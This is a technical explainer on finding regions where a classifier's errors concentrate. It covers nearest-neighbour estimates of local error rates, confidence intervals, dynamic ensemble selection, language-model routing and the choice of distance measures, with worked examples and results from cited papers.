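# Finding where a classifier's errors concentrate from labelled samples and distances between inputs

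## What is an error region, and why does average accuracy hide it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it may label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a census record "earns over $50,000 a year" or "earns $50,000 or less". Most classifiers learn to do this from training data, a collection of inputs with their correct answers. Developers usually summarize a classifier's performance by its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly. An error region is a set of inputs close to one another on which the classifier is wrong clearly more often than on average. A classifier with high accuracy can have several error regions, and the accuracy figure does not show where they are. An error map estimates how often the classifier is wrong in each part of the input space.

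### Basic terms

A classifier is either right or wrong on a single input, and only someone who knows the correct answer can tell which. Developers therefore hold back a labelled evaluation set, which consists of inputs with known correct answers that were not used in training. The training inputs are a poor substitute because training fits the classifier to their answers, so it makes unusually few mistakes on them.

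Calling inputs "close" requires a distance, a rule that gives every pair of inputs a number, small for similar pairs and large for dissimilar ones. For census records, the rule could count the attributes on which two people differ. For photographs, it could add up the differences between pixels, but two pictures of the same dog may then be far apart if the dog is slightly further left in one of them. Developers therefore often measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents its inputs. A common choice of embedding is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, just before the layer that scores the classes. The k nearest neighbours of an input are the k stored samples closest to it.

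A confidence score is a number computed from the classifier's output that should be high when the answer is right. Most neural classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns their raw outputs into one probability per class, and the usual confidence score is the highest of these probabilities.

### The local error rate

Let X be an input drawn at random from those the classifier meets, Y its correct answer and f(X) the classifier's answer. The local error rate at a point x is

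r(x) = P(f(X) ≠ Y | X = x),

the probability that the classifier is wrong, given that the input is x. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, a method for spotting wrong predictions, define the same quantity and note that its average over the data is the classifier's overall error rate. They keep it apart from a second quantity, one minus the probability that the classifier itself assigns to its answer. The second is easy to compute, but it comes close to r(x) only if the classifier's probabilities match the true ones.

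A single point can have an error probability because the input does not always determine the answer. Two people with identical census records, for example, can have different incomes. *Minimax Optimal Algorithms with Fixed-k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022), which calls the local error rate pointwise risk, gives its minimum for a task with two classes. If η(x) is the probability that the correct class at x is 1, even the best possible classifier is wrong there with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). If 40% of the people with a certain record earn over $50,000, every classifier that uses only the record will be wrong about at least 40% of the people with that record. So a high r(x) can point to a defect in the classifier or to inputs that are hard for any classifier, and more training on the same attributes helps only in the first case.

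In other tasks, the input determines the correct answer. A photograph either shows a frog or doesn't, so if a classifier always gives the same answer to the same photograph, r(x) at an exact point is either 0 or 1. The useful quantity is then the average of r over inputs at or very near x, which the term "local error rate" also covers. We can't calculate r(x) from an input whose answer is unknown, but we can estimate it from labelled inputs nearby. For example, *OCCAM* (Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan, 2024) estimates a classifier's chance of success on a new image from the nearest image in a labelled sample.

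The error rate of a region A is the average of r(x) over the inputs that fall in it:

r(A) = P(f(X) ≠ Y | X ∈ A) = E[r(X) | X ∈ A].

If the region holds a share p of all inputs, the overall error rate e is p · r(A) plus (1 − p) times the error rate everywhere else. A small p makes the first term small whatever r(A) may be. Take an invented evaluation set of 10,000 inputs, 200 of which lie in one region:

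| | Inputs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The region | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 380 | 3.9% |
| Whole set | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The classifier is 95% accurate overall but wrong on more than half of the inputs in the region. If it were wrong on all 200 inputs there, overall accuracy would drop only to 94.2%. Since p · r(A) cannot exceed e, r(A) is at most e/p, so the overall error rate limits the error rate of a small region less than that of a large one. With an overall error rate of 5%, a region that holds a fifth of the inputs can have an error rate of at most 25%, and one that holds a tenth can reach 50%. If a region holds 5% of the inputs or fewer, the classifier could be wrong on every input in it.

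The word "clearly" in the definition of an error region stands for a threshold that the investigator has to choose. Definitions also differ in what a group is compared with in the literature on slice discovery, the automatic search for coherent groups of inputs (slices) on which a classifier underperforms. In the usual definition, which *GH-ESD* (2025) sets out, a group is an error slice if its mean error exceeds the overall mean by more than a preset amount. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) instead compares inputs that have some attribute with inputs that lack it. The choice of comparison hardly matters for the invented region above, because its 60% error rate is far from both the overall 5% and the 3.9% outside the region. It matters for large groups, because their own errors strongly affect the overall mean.

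### Errors "in the language of the problem"

In an early paper, *Characterizing Model Errors and Differences*, Bay and Pazzani (2000) argued that a single error figure is not enough because classifiers do not perform equally well everywhere. They argued that an evaluation should describe errors in the feature space, meaning in terms of the inputs' attributes. They wanted this description "in the language of the problem" so that a designer could act on it by sending doubtful cases to a person, collecting more data like the cases the classifier handles poorly, or building a separate model for those cases.

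They run the classifier on test data, add a column marking each prediction 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and then search for combinations of attributes and values under which that column is unusually often 0 or 1. They tried this on a decision tree that predicts from census attributes whether a person earns more than $50,000. The tree got 13,811 test cases right and 2,470 wrong, an accuracy of about 85%. It was 13 percentage points less accurate than average on married people, which meant 925 extra errors. These figures imply that married people made up a little over two fifths of the test set, and that the tree was about 23 points less accurate on them than on everyone else. On women, it was 8 points more accurate than average.

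The largest gap among their simple rules was for people who earn over $50,000. The tree was right about 59% of the time on this group, 26 points below its average accuracy. This is useful to know, but the group is not a region of inputs in the sense used here. Income is what the tree has to predict, so we can't tell from a new record alone whether the person belongs to the group. We can, however, check whether someone is married or works in craft and repair before we know their income.

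The rules found depended heavily on the search method. C5, a standard rule learner, missed both of the simple rules just given, about married people and about high earners, and produced many rules that covered only a handful of cases. STUCCO, a more exhaustive search, found both simple rules. Bay and Pazzani also drew 20 random samples of 5,000 test records and measured how much the rule sets from different samples overlapped. On a scale from 0 (no rule in common) to 1 (identical), C5 scored 0.25 and STUCCO 0.54. Even STUCCO gave noticeably different lists of weak spots from different samples of the same population, which is a reason to be careful with any single list.

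Many recent cases come from medicine. Medical imaging researchers use the term hidden stratification when a system does well on average but fails on a clinically meaningful subset of patients. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), such failures often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups, which do not always match the information developers have on file. Accuracy can also mislead within a subgroup. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) lists subgroups found for one clinical classifier, including men with a high body-mass index. Accuracy in that subgroup was 0.89, but sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the classifier detects, was 0.10 (± 0.10). Specificity, the share of unaffected patients whom the classifier clears, was 0.95. Together, these figures imply that about 7% of the men had the condition. The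 classifier could therefore miss nine in ten of the affected men and still be right about most of the subgroup, just as errors in a small region have little effect on average accuracy.

### Unfamiliar, unsure and wrong

When people ask whether to trust a classifier on some input, they easily confuse three things: whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the classifier's confidence score is low, and whether the classifier is wrong. Only the last is an error, and r(x) measures only that.

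The clearest separation of the first from the last comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Their subject is the runtime monitor, a component that rejects unsafe predictions while a system is in use. Many monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a different source or of a different kind than the training data. Guérin and colleagues set against this the scope of a model f, the set of inputs on which it is correct:

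D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer. In terms of the local error rate, r(x) is 0 inside the scope and 1 outside it, and an error region is a neighbourhood in which an unusually large share of the inputs lies outside. The scope belongs to one particular model. If a developer trains a second network on the same data, the set of familiar inputs stays the same but the scope will probably change.

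Their illustration uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a network with an accuracy of 0.937 on the unaltered test images. As they brightened the images in three steps, accuracy fell to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379. The network correctly classified an unfamiliar input, a photograph of a cat at the most extreme brightness, and misclassified a familiar one, an unaltered photograph of a frog. It was also wrong on 127 of its 50,000 training images, which are as familiar as any input can be. The brightness series also shows how hard it is to say where "unfamiliar" begins, because the images already look different at the first step, yet the network still classifies four out of five correctly.

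Guérin and colleagues tested how well a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch a network's errors. They could simulate one because they knew which images they had added from outside. They combined each of three familiar image collections with nine kinds of unfamiliar images and ran two network designs on every combination. In the easiest setting, the added images belonged to classes the network had never learned, so it was bound to get them wrong. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because those errors fell on familiar images. With altered images it missed more, and it also rejected many correct answers. The 7% figure depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, but the direction of the result follows from the definitions. Familiarity still has some merit as a stand-in, because one can measure it on a new input without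 knowing the correct answer, which isn't possible for membership of the scope.

Uncertainty doesn't always match the other two properties either. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its confidence averaged 91%. On digits that it misclassified, its confidence averaged 86%. These scores are far too high to be used as probabilities of being correct, but they are still useful for ranking digits. When a correctly classified digit was paired at random with a misclassified one, the correctly classified digit had the higher score about 97% of the time.

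More recent work finds the same separation in larger networks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the aeroplane happens to have features that distinguish cats from dogs. The reverse happens in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, many of which show objects from several classes. Networks trained on ImageNet are less confident about these pictures, even though the pictures come from the same source as the training data. This uncertainty is reasonable because more than one label would be correct.

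### When the inputs or the answers change

All of these rates depend on the population of inputs and the relation between inputs and answers, and either can change after the evaluation. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of an algorithm that predicts unplanned readmission with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The small drop may be harmless, or it may come from one subgroup of patients. If a tenth of the patients account for all of it, accuracy among them is 20 points lower in the second hospital.

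Two kinds of change can produce such a drop. Covariate shift changes how often each kind of input occurs but not the correct answer for a given input, so error regions gain or lose weight in the average. Outcome shift changes the correct answer for a given input, or its probability, and can alter r(x) itself.

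## How do labelled samples and a distance give an error rate for each place?

The local error rate r(x) is a probability, and the classifier's result on each labelled input near x, right or wrong, is roughly one trial of it. The simplest estimate of r(x) is therefore the share of errors among the labelled inputs nearest to x. This estimate requires a labelled evaluation set, the classifier's answers on it and a distance, and choosing the distance is a separate problem.

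### The basic estimate

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the classifier f on every input xᵢ in the labelled evaluation set. Record eᵢ = 1 if its answer differs from the correct answer yᵢ, and eᵢ = 0 if the two agree.
2. Take a query x, the input whose surroundings are of interest, and compute its distance d(x, xᵢ) to every stored input.
3. Keep the k nearest neighbours of x. Call this set N(x).
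4. Divide the number of errors in N(x) by k.

As a formula, the estimate is

r̂(x) = (1/k) · Σ eᵢ, summed over the inputs i in N(x).

The estimate doesn't use the correct answer for the query, so it works on new inputs. A developer does the first step once and repeats the other three for each query. The estimates for many queries together make an error map. Ding and colleagues use only the nearest labelled image, which is the case k = 1, so their estimate can only be 0 or 1.

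The basic formula counts the nearest neighbour and the k-th nearest equally. A weighted version gives closer inputs more influence:

r̂(x) = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = K(d(x, xᵢ)/h).

K is a kernel, a function that falls as its argument grows, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls. With a kernel, the sum can run over the whole evaluation set because distant inputs get weights close to zero. Suppose a query has five neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the classifier is wrong on the first and the fourth. The unweighted estimate is 40%. If each weight is one divided by the distance, the estimate rises to 55%, mainly because of the error on the nearest neighbour. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, since the five weighted neighbours here provide about as much information as 3.6 equally weighted ones.

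The stored inputs must not come from the training data, because a classifier makes unusually few mistakes on it. For the network that Guérin and colleagues tested, a map built from the training images would have underestimated the average error rate by a factor of about 25. The map could also have shown the wrong regions as high in error, since a network that memorizes its hardest training examples makes no errors on them, even though new inputs near them are the most likely to be misclassified. For a similar reason, a developer who tests the estimator on the evaluation set itself has to leave each input out of its own neighbourhood.

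### How many neighbours?

Consider an invented evaluation set of 2,000 labelled inputs with 160 errors, an overall error rate of 8%. Around one query, the counts are as follows:

| Neighbours (k) | Share of evaluation set | Errors | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25% | 2 | 40% | 12–77% |
| 25 | 1.25% | 7 | 28% | 14–48% |
| 200 | 10% | 24 | 12% | 8–17% |

These are Wilson intervals, which behave better than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" when counts are small. For an observed share p among k neighbours, the interval is

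[p + z²/2k ± z·√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k), with z = 1.96.

With five neighbours, the data are consistent with error rates from slightly above average to three in four. With 200, the interval is narrow, but it describes a tenth of the evaluation set. The classifier is wrong on 5 of the 20 inputs ranked 6th to 25th by distance from the query, or 25%. It is wrong on 17 of the 175 ranked 26th to 200th, or just under 10%. Most of the 200 neighbours are therefore in a region where the classifier does about as well as usual, and including them makes the estimate lower than the error rate close to the query.

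The estimate has two sources of error. Noise comes from having few trials. Its typical size is √(r(1 − r)/k), so it shrinks as k grows. Blurring comes from using inputs that are not at x, and it usually grows with k. The Wilson interval measures only the noise in the neighbourhood's average error rate, and the rate at x can lie well outside it. The interval also applies only if x was chosen in advance, because searching all 2,000 neighbourhoods for the worst one will turn up some that look bad by chance.

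For this query, k = 25 is a reasonable compromise because the estimate is clearly above 8% and the neighbourhood is still small. A developer can choose k for the whole map by predicting each eᵢ from its neighbours with several values of k and keeping the value with the smallest average squared error. This k is good on average, but a small error region can still need a smaller k.

More labelled inputs make it possible to reduce both noise and blurring. The estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges on the true r(x) as the number n of labelled inputs grows, if k grows without limit while k/n goes to zero. Increasing k removes the noise, which would remain if k were fixed at 5, however large the set became. The neighbourhood also closes in on x because k/n goes to zero, whereas the estimate would stay blurred if k were always a tenth of n. Setting k to the square root of n satisfies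 both conditions, giving 45 neighbours out of 2,000 (2.2%) and 447 out of 200,000 (0.22%). Convergence also requires that inputs occur near x and that r does not jump there.

The estimate can improve very slowly as labelled inputs are added. Suppose that the error rate r changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance and that the inputs spread over d dimensions. The k nearest of n labelled inputs then lie within a distance proportional to (k/n)^(1/d), and the blurring from averaging over them grows in proportion to that distance. The noise is proportional to 1/√k. The two balance when k is proportional to n^(2/(d+2)), and the estimate's total error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving that error takes 2^(d+2) times as many labelled inputs, which is 16 times as many in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in ten.

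### Regions of competence

The estimate comes from research on dynamic classifier selection, in which a developer trains a pool of classifiers and chooses which one to use for each query. The labelled neighbours that guide the choice form the region of competence. *META-DES* (Cruz, Sabourin and colleagues, 2018) reviews these methods and reports that some draw the region from the training set and others from separate validation data. Using separate validation data avoids the optimism described above.

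Woods and colleagues proposed two of the standard rules. Overall local accuracy picks the classifier with the highest share of correct answers in the region of competence, and so the lowest r̂(x). Local class accuracy also depends on the label each classifier gives the query. If a classifier labels the query "cat", the rule uses only the neighbours that the classifier also labels "cat" and computes the share it gets right. Suppose it is right on five of seven neighbours, and both mistakes are cats that it labelled "dog". Its overall local accuracy is 5/7, but its local class accuracy for "cat" is 1. Local class accuracy can be the better measure if a classifier's mistakes near x all go in one direction, though it leaves fewer neighbours to count.

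Ko and colleagues introduced a family of rules called KNORA, short for k-nearest oracles. In this literature, an oracle is an imaginary selector that always picks a classifier with the correct answer if the pool contains one. KNORA-Eliminate takes a vote among only the classifiers that are right on all k neighbours. If there are none, it drops the farthest neighbour and tries again until at least one classifier is right on all the remaining neighbours, as *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance* (2022) describes. KNORA-Union includes every classifier that is right on at least one neighbour and, according to *On dynamic ensemble selection and data preprocessing for multi-class imbalance learning* (2018), gives it one vote for each neighbour it gets right.

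A perfect record on a few neighbours is weak evidence. With no errors on seven neighbours, the Wilson interval for the error rate extends up to 35%, or to 56% if the method has to shrink the region to three. The rule also works badly when some labels are wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, about 30% of seven-neighbour regions contain at least one bad label. KNORA-Eliminate then removes the classifiers that answered that neighbour correctly and keeps any that agree with the wrong label.

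Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren (2018) studied this weakness in *A Method For Dynamic Ensemble Selection*. They trained pools of ten perceptrons (simple linear classifiers), each on a different random resample of the training data, and applied KNORA-Eliminate with seven neighbours. They then plotted the misclassified points on Banana, an artificial task with two classes and two attributes. Some of these points lay well inside their own class but had a stray point of the other class nearby. A perceptron that classifies the stray point correctly looks locally competent, but it has probably fitted its boundary to an exception, and so misclassifies the query.

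They then compared KNORA-Eliminate on nine data sets with plain nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each point the commonest class among its neighbours. Four of the nine show the range of results, in per cent correct:

| Data set | Nearest neighbours alone | KNORA-Eliminate | Vote of all ten | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 90.3 | 88.8 | 81.4 | 94.8 |
| Liver disorders | 65.8 | 63.9 | 62.8 | 90.1 |
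| Image segmentation | 85.7 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 90.0 |
| Vehicle | 72.4 | 81.2 | 82.2 | 96.8 |

KNORA-Eliminate did worse than nearest neighbours alone on seven of the nine, and worse than a simple vote of all ten perceptrons on five. Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren conclude that the quality of the neighbourhoods limits dynamic selection. The Vehicle result shows that this limit is not strict, because good classifiers can succeed where the neighbours' own classes mislead. *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (2018) addresses the general question of why one should use a query's neighbours to select classifiers when those neighbours could classify the query themselves.

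Their remedy first filters out every validation sample whose neighbours mostly belong to another class. It then adjusts the distance to each stored sample, dividing it by that sample's distance to the nearest sample of a different class, so that samples near a class boundary count as farther away. With both changes, accuracy improved significantly on five of the nine data sets. On image segmentation, it rose from 59.1% to 88.7% when the filter checked one neighbour, but only to 63.9% when it checked three. On two data sets, the adjusted distance worked better without the filter, probably because the filter had removed useful samples.

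Such a filter is riskier for an error map than for selection. Where the classes truly overlap, some correctly labelled inputs will disagree with their neighbours, and the classifier often gets these inputs wrong. If a developer deletes them, the map shows low error rates where r(x) cannot be low. Leaving wrong labels in has the opposite effect. In a task with two classes, if a share ρ of the labels is wrong at random, the measured error rate is r(1 − ρ) + (1 − r)ρ. With ρ = 5%, a classifier that is never wrong appears to be wrong 5% of the time, and a true rate of 8% appears as 12.2%. Having someone check the labels of the apparent errors and of a sample of the apparent successes is therefore safer than deleting inputs by rule.

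### Routing queries between language models

Recent work applies the same method, overall local accuracy, to language models instead of classifiers. A router sends each query to one of several models, often to avoid paying for an expensive model when a cheap one would do. A nearest-neighbour router stores past queries with a score for each model's answer. For a new query, it averages each model's scores over the k most similar stored queries and picks the model with the highest average. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) describes this router in its list of baseline methods. Many routers also subtract a multiple of each model's cost from its score before choosing.

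*Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) compared nearest-neighbour routing with more elaborate routers on ten combinations of text benchmark and model pool. It scored each router by the area under a curve of performance against cost, scaled to a maximum of 100. Random choice averaged 40.35 and an oracle 64.91. Nearest-neighbour routing averaged 49.23 with k = 10 and 52.68 with k = 100. A linear model did slightly better than the k = 100 router, at 53.14, and a small neural network slightly worse, at 51.71.

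The effect of k varied widely. On a set of instruction-following queries for OpenAI models, going from 10 to 100 neighbours changed the score only from 57.33 to 57.38. On a harder set for the Qwen2.5 models, it raised the score from 39.67 to 56.18. Routing by ten neighbours was therefore worse on that set than choosing a model at random, which scored 41.98. With only ten noisy trials per model, the wrong model can easily score highest by luck, and this becomes more likely as more models are compared.

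The method can work only if similar queries tend to have similar results, which Li calls locality. Li tested for this by measuring how closely the models' scores on the two queries in a pair agreed, then grouping the pairs by distance. Agreement fell as distance grew, with correlations of −0.815 on a set of school science questions and −0.875 on a set of school mathematics problems. If these are correlations between group averages, as the description suggests, they overstate how well distance predicts agreement for a single pair. A developer can still run the check on an evaluation set with little effort before trusting any neighbourhood estimate.

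Li also estimated how many dimensions the text embeddings really use, and found between about 2 and 28, compared with the 768 numbers in each embedding. In the paper's theorem, the number of samples required grows like 1/δ^d, where d is the number of dimensions and δ is the radius within which queries count as similar. Halving the radius therefore takes four times the data if d is 2 and about 268 million times if d is 28. Li regards the estimated dimensions as low enough to favour nearest neighbours, but this growth makes that doubtful at the upper end of the range.

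*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger, later test of how much the local estimates add, covering 21 routers on five benchmarks. Nearest-neighbour routing, which uses a simple local average, picked a model with a correct answer 76.95% of the time on average, almost as often as the best method (77.01%). Even the best configurations were between 10.6 and 29.4 percentage points below the oracle, depending on the benchmark.

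Most of that shortfall came from hard queries, which Lu and colleagues define as queries that at most three models (or 30% of the models, in larger pools) answer correctly. Hard queries made up between 8.5% and 43.2% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle. Nearest-neighbour routing chose a model that answered correctly for only 33% to 48% of them. The routers they examined mostly chose whichever model was strongest overall, whether or not the query was hard. The neighbourhood averages reflected the models' general ability but gave little information about which model would succeed on a particular query.

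Noise in the stored scores explains little of this gap. When Lu and colleagues replaced single answers with the majority result of ten on one benchmark, about 93% of the gap remained. With about 13 times as many stored queries and a larger embedding network, nearest-neighbour routing gained only 0.49 points, which is consistent with slow convergence in many dimensions. Lu and colleagues suspect a deeper cause is that a query's meaning doesn't reveal what makes it difficult for a model, and they suggest also giving routers part of a model's attempted answer.

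The gain from nearest-neighbour routing over always using the best single model can also vary between settings. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), routing scored 0.725 and the best single model 0.727 at one setting, while at another they scored 0.691 and 0.648. An oracle scored about 0.91 at both.

A router only has to rank the models correctly, so it makes the same choices even if every local error rate is estimated ten points too low. An error map also has to get the rates themselves right, so good routing results don't show that the estimates are accurate.

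### Fitting a model of the error and choosing what to label

A nearest-neighbour estimate of the error rate at a place uses the labelled inputs closest to that place. Where none are nearby, the estimate relies on distant inputs, and labelling more inputs at random adds few in the places that matter. The alternative is to fit a statistical model to the classifier's errors and use it to choose which input to label next.

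*Quantifying Local Model Validity using Active Learning* (Lämmle, Bogoclu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method of this kind for models that predict a number. Let δ(x) be the difference between the model's prediction and the true value, and let ξ be the largest error the user can tolerate. The model is locally valid at x if |δ(x)| ≤ ξ. The task is to find the region where the model is valid, whose boundary is the set of points where |δ(x)| = ξ.

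The error model is a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve or surface to the observed errors. At every input x, it gives an estimate μ(x) of the error and a standard deviation σ(x) that measures the estimate's uncertainty. The method labels a small initial set of inputs spread evenly over the space and fits the Gaussian process. It then draws thousands of candidate inputs and computes, for each, the probability that the current map is wrong about whether the model is valid there. It labels the candidate with the highest probability, refits, and repeats until the average probability is low enough or the budget runs out.

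Suppose that ξ = 1 and σ = 0.3 at three candidates, and that the best guesses for the error are 0.2, 0.8 and 3. The map marks the model as valid at the first two, where the probability that the error really exceeds 1 is about 0.4% and 25% respectively. It marks the model as invalid at the third, which is almost certainly correct. The method therefore labels the second candidate, where the map is most likely to be wrong. It doesn't label the third, because the exact size of a large error doesn't matter to the user. The full method also has a setting that shifts labels towards less explored areas.

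Lämmle and colleagues first tested the method on mathematical functions that stood in for the error. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of inputs declared valid that really are) with recall (the share of valid inputs that the method declares valid). Averaged over the labelling process, the method's F1 score was 76.5%, compared with 74.6% for random labelling. They then applied the method to four types of trained model. In the hardest case on one of the two test functions, with eight input dimensions and 480 labels, precision was 94.5% compared with 92.2% for random labelling, but recall was 92.1% compared with 96.8%. The method therefore declared fewer inputs valid by mistake but rejected more valid ones, which is a sensible trade-off where safety matters. The precision figures are less impressive than they look because the models were already valid on 75% to 99% of the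 input space.

The definition of a valid region carries over to classifiers if the user sets a tolerance τ for the local error rate r(x) and asks where r(x) ≤ τ. So does the idea of labelling where the map is most likely to be wrong about whether a place is within the tolerance. But the method needs more labels for a classifier. With a numerical output and little measurement noise, a single observation with an error of 0.1 against a tolerance of 1 shows that the model is comfortably valid at that point. A classifier's answer is only right or wrong, so a developer needs roughly 250 labels from the same neighbourhood to tell a local error rate of 25% from a tolerance of 20% by two standard errors. The noise variance, r(1 − r), also depends on the error rate being estimated, whereas Lämmle and colleagues assume the same noise everywhere. A classifier version therefore needs an error model for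 yes-or-no outcomes.

Inputs chosen this way cluster near the boundary of the valid region, so their overall error rate is not the classifier's error rate in use. To estimate that rate, the developer has to weight the labelled inputs by how often each kind occurs in use, or keep a separate random sample. Lämmle and colleagues avoid the issue by treating every part of the input space as equally important, which suits an engineering component better than a classifier whose inputs are mostly of a few common kinds.

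Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti (2018), in *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection*, fitted an error model for dynamic selection by training a small neural network to predict whether a given classifier would be right on a given query. The network's inputs included whether the classifier was right on each of the query's seven nearest neighbours, its overall accuracy on those neighbours, and its confidence, measured by the query's distance from its decision boundary. They divided each data set into quarters, one to train the classifiers, one to train the error model, one to supply neighbours and one for testing, so that no stage reused labels from an earlier one.

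The error model did not transfer well between tasks. On a data set of liver disorders, it predicted correctness with 69% accuracy when trained on the same task and 53% when trained on another. On sonar signals, the figure fell from 76% to 61%. A developer who wants a fitted error model therefore needs labels from the task at hand. With a good embedding, that model may do little better than a nearest-neighbour average. On the hard queries in the routing study, the typical trained router was within 1.5 percentage points of the nearest-neighbour average, sometimes above it and sometimes below.

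## Which distance puts similar failures next to each other?

A neighbourhood average is a good estimate of the local error rate only if nearby inputs fail alike, and the distance determines which inputs are nearby. Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays often fails on images from one make of scanner. If the distance is sensitive to the marks this scanner leaves, its images lie close together and the error map shows a region of high error. If the distance mostly reflects the patient's build, the same images are scattered among those from other scanners, and every neighbourhood has an error rate near the average, even though the classifier makes the same mistakes.

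### Distances on the attributes

For tabular data, the usual starting point is standardized Euclidean distance:

d(x, x′) = √( Σⱼ ((xⱼ − x′ⱼ)/sⱼ)² ),

where sⱼ is the standard deviation of attribute j. Suppose two census records differ by 20 years in age and $200 in investment gains, and the standard deviations are 13 years and $7,000. In raw units the $200 counts for more than the 20 years. After standardizing, the differences are about 1.5 and 0.03.

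This distance treats one standard deviation as equally important in every attribute. If failures depend on two attributes out of fifty, the other 48 largely determine which records are neighbours, and the map doesn't show where the failures concentrate. Rare yes-or-no attributes cause the opposite problem, because a single one can dominate the distance. If 1% of people have some attribute, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so two records that differ in it are about ten standard deviations apart on that attribute alone.

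A developer can instead multiply each squared term by a weight wⱼ for the attribute's importance to the classifier:

d(x, x′) = √( Σⱼ wⱼ((xⱼ − x′ⱼ)/sⱼ)² ).

One way to measure an attribute's importance is to shuffle its values and see how much accuracy the classifier loses. The dissimilarity index, which measures how far an input is from the training data, weights attributes by this kind of importance. If the classifier relies mostly on age, education and marital status, these weights make two married graduates of the same age close neighbours, even if they differ in many other attributes.

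Weighting each attribute by its importance to the classifier hides errors that come from ignoring an attribute. If people in one region have different incomes from similar people elsewhere and the classifier doesn't use region, its errors will concentrate there. But region then gets a weight near zero, so the distance doesn't separate these people from similar people elsewhere. Importance is also averaged over all inputs, so an attribute that matters only for a small group gets a small weight.

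Mahalanobis distance takes account of correlations between attributes:

d(x, x′) = √( (x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′) ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each attribute and the covariance of each pair. If the attributes are uncorrelated, this is the standardized Euclidean distance. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.9. One pair of people differs by one standard deviation in both, with the taller person also heavier. In another pair, the taller person is lighter by the same amount. The standardized Euclidean distance is 1.41 for both pairs, but the Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 for the first and 4.47 for the second, because the second difference is much more unusual.

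Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Data Quality*, compared distances by scoring how much closer an input is to the centre of its own class than to the centres of other classes. On artificial data with two elongated classes and one round one, the Mahalanobis score isolated a group of 178 points on which a classifier was 25% accurate. The best group from the Euclidean score had 209 points, on which the classifier was 34% accurate. They also tried three distances on four collections of text. The Mahalanobis score did best on three of the collections, though only narrowly on two of those, and the Euclidean score did best on the fourth. The scores depend on each input's correct class, so they can describe known errors but can't be used to estimate the error rate for new inputs.

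Mahalanobis distance also requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix Σ. The text embeddings in these tests had 384 dimensions, so Σ had 73,920 distinct entries, and in one collection the median class had only 25 examples. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimate has no inverse unless the developer adjusts it. Even with enough data, the distance magnifies differences in directions where the inputs hardly vary. If those differences are noise, it will place similar failures far apart.

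Chemists often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a list of bits that each mark whether some small structure occurs in it. The usual comparison is Tanimoto similarity, the number of marked bits two molecules share divided by the number marked in at least one of them:

d(x, x′) = 1 − c/(a + b − c),

where a and b are the numbers of marked bits in each molecule and c is the number they share. With a = 40, b = 50 and c = 30, the distance is 0.5. This works well when a classifier fails on a whole chemical family. It works badly when a small change of structure greatly changes a molecule's effect, because the fingerprints stay almost the same. If the fingerprint doesn't record handedness, two mirror-image molecules are at distance 0 even if only one of them is active.

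### Why high dimension hurts

All of these distances become less useful as the number of attributes grows. Suppose inputs are spread uniformly over a cube with sides of length 1, and a smaller cube is to hold 1% of them. In d dimensions its side must be 0.01^(1/d):

| Dimensions | Side of a cube holding 1% of the points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 28 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.955 |

In 100 dimensions, a neighbourhood containing only 1% of the inputs covers more than 95% of the range of every attribute, so an average over it can hardly describe a particular place.

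Distances also become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. In two dimensions, the distance from a query to the nearest of 2,000 random points is typically about 2% of the average distance. In 100 dimensions it is about 80%, so a small change to the distance measure can replace most of the k nearest neighbours. If only two of 100 equally scaled attributes affect the classifier's errors, those two contribute on average 2% of the squared distance.

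This is less of a problem for real inputs because they don't fill the space. Attributes depend on one another, and most arrangements of pixels are not photographs. A good embedding also leaves out much of the variation that doesn't matter, such as the exact position of a dog in a picture. But even at 28 dimensions, the upper end of Li's estimates for text embeddings, the cube in the table still has a side of 0.85. The improvement also depends on the embedding leaving out the right variation.

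### Distances in an embedding

Let h(x) be the classifier's own embedding of x. The distance is

d(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

or one minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which ignores their lengths. A developer gets these embeddings at no extra cost. The distance reflects what the classifier has learned to distinguish, which is an advantage when its errors come from confusing things it partly distinguishes.

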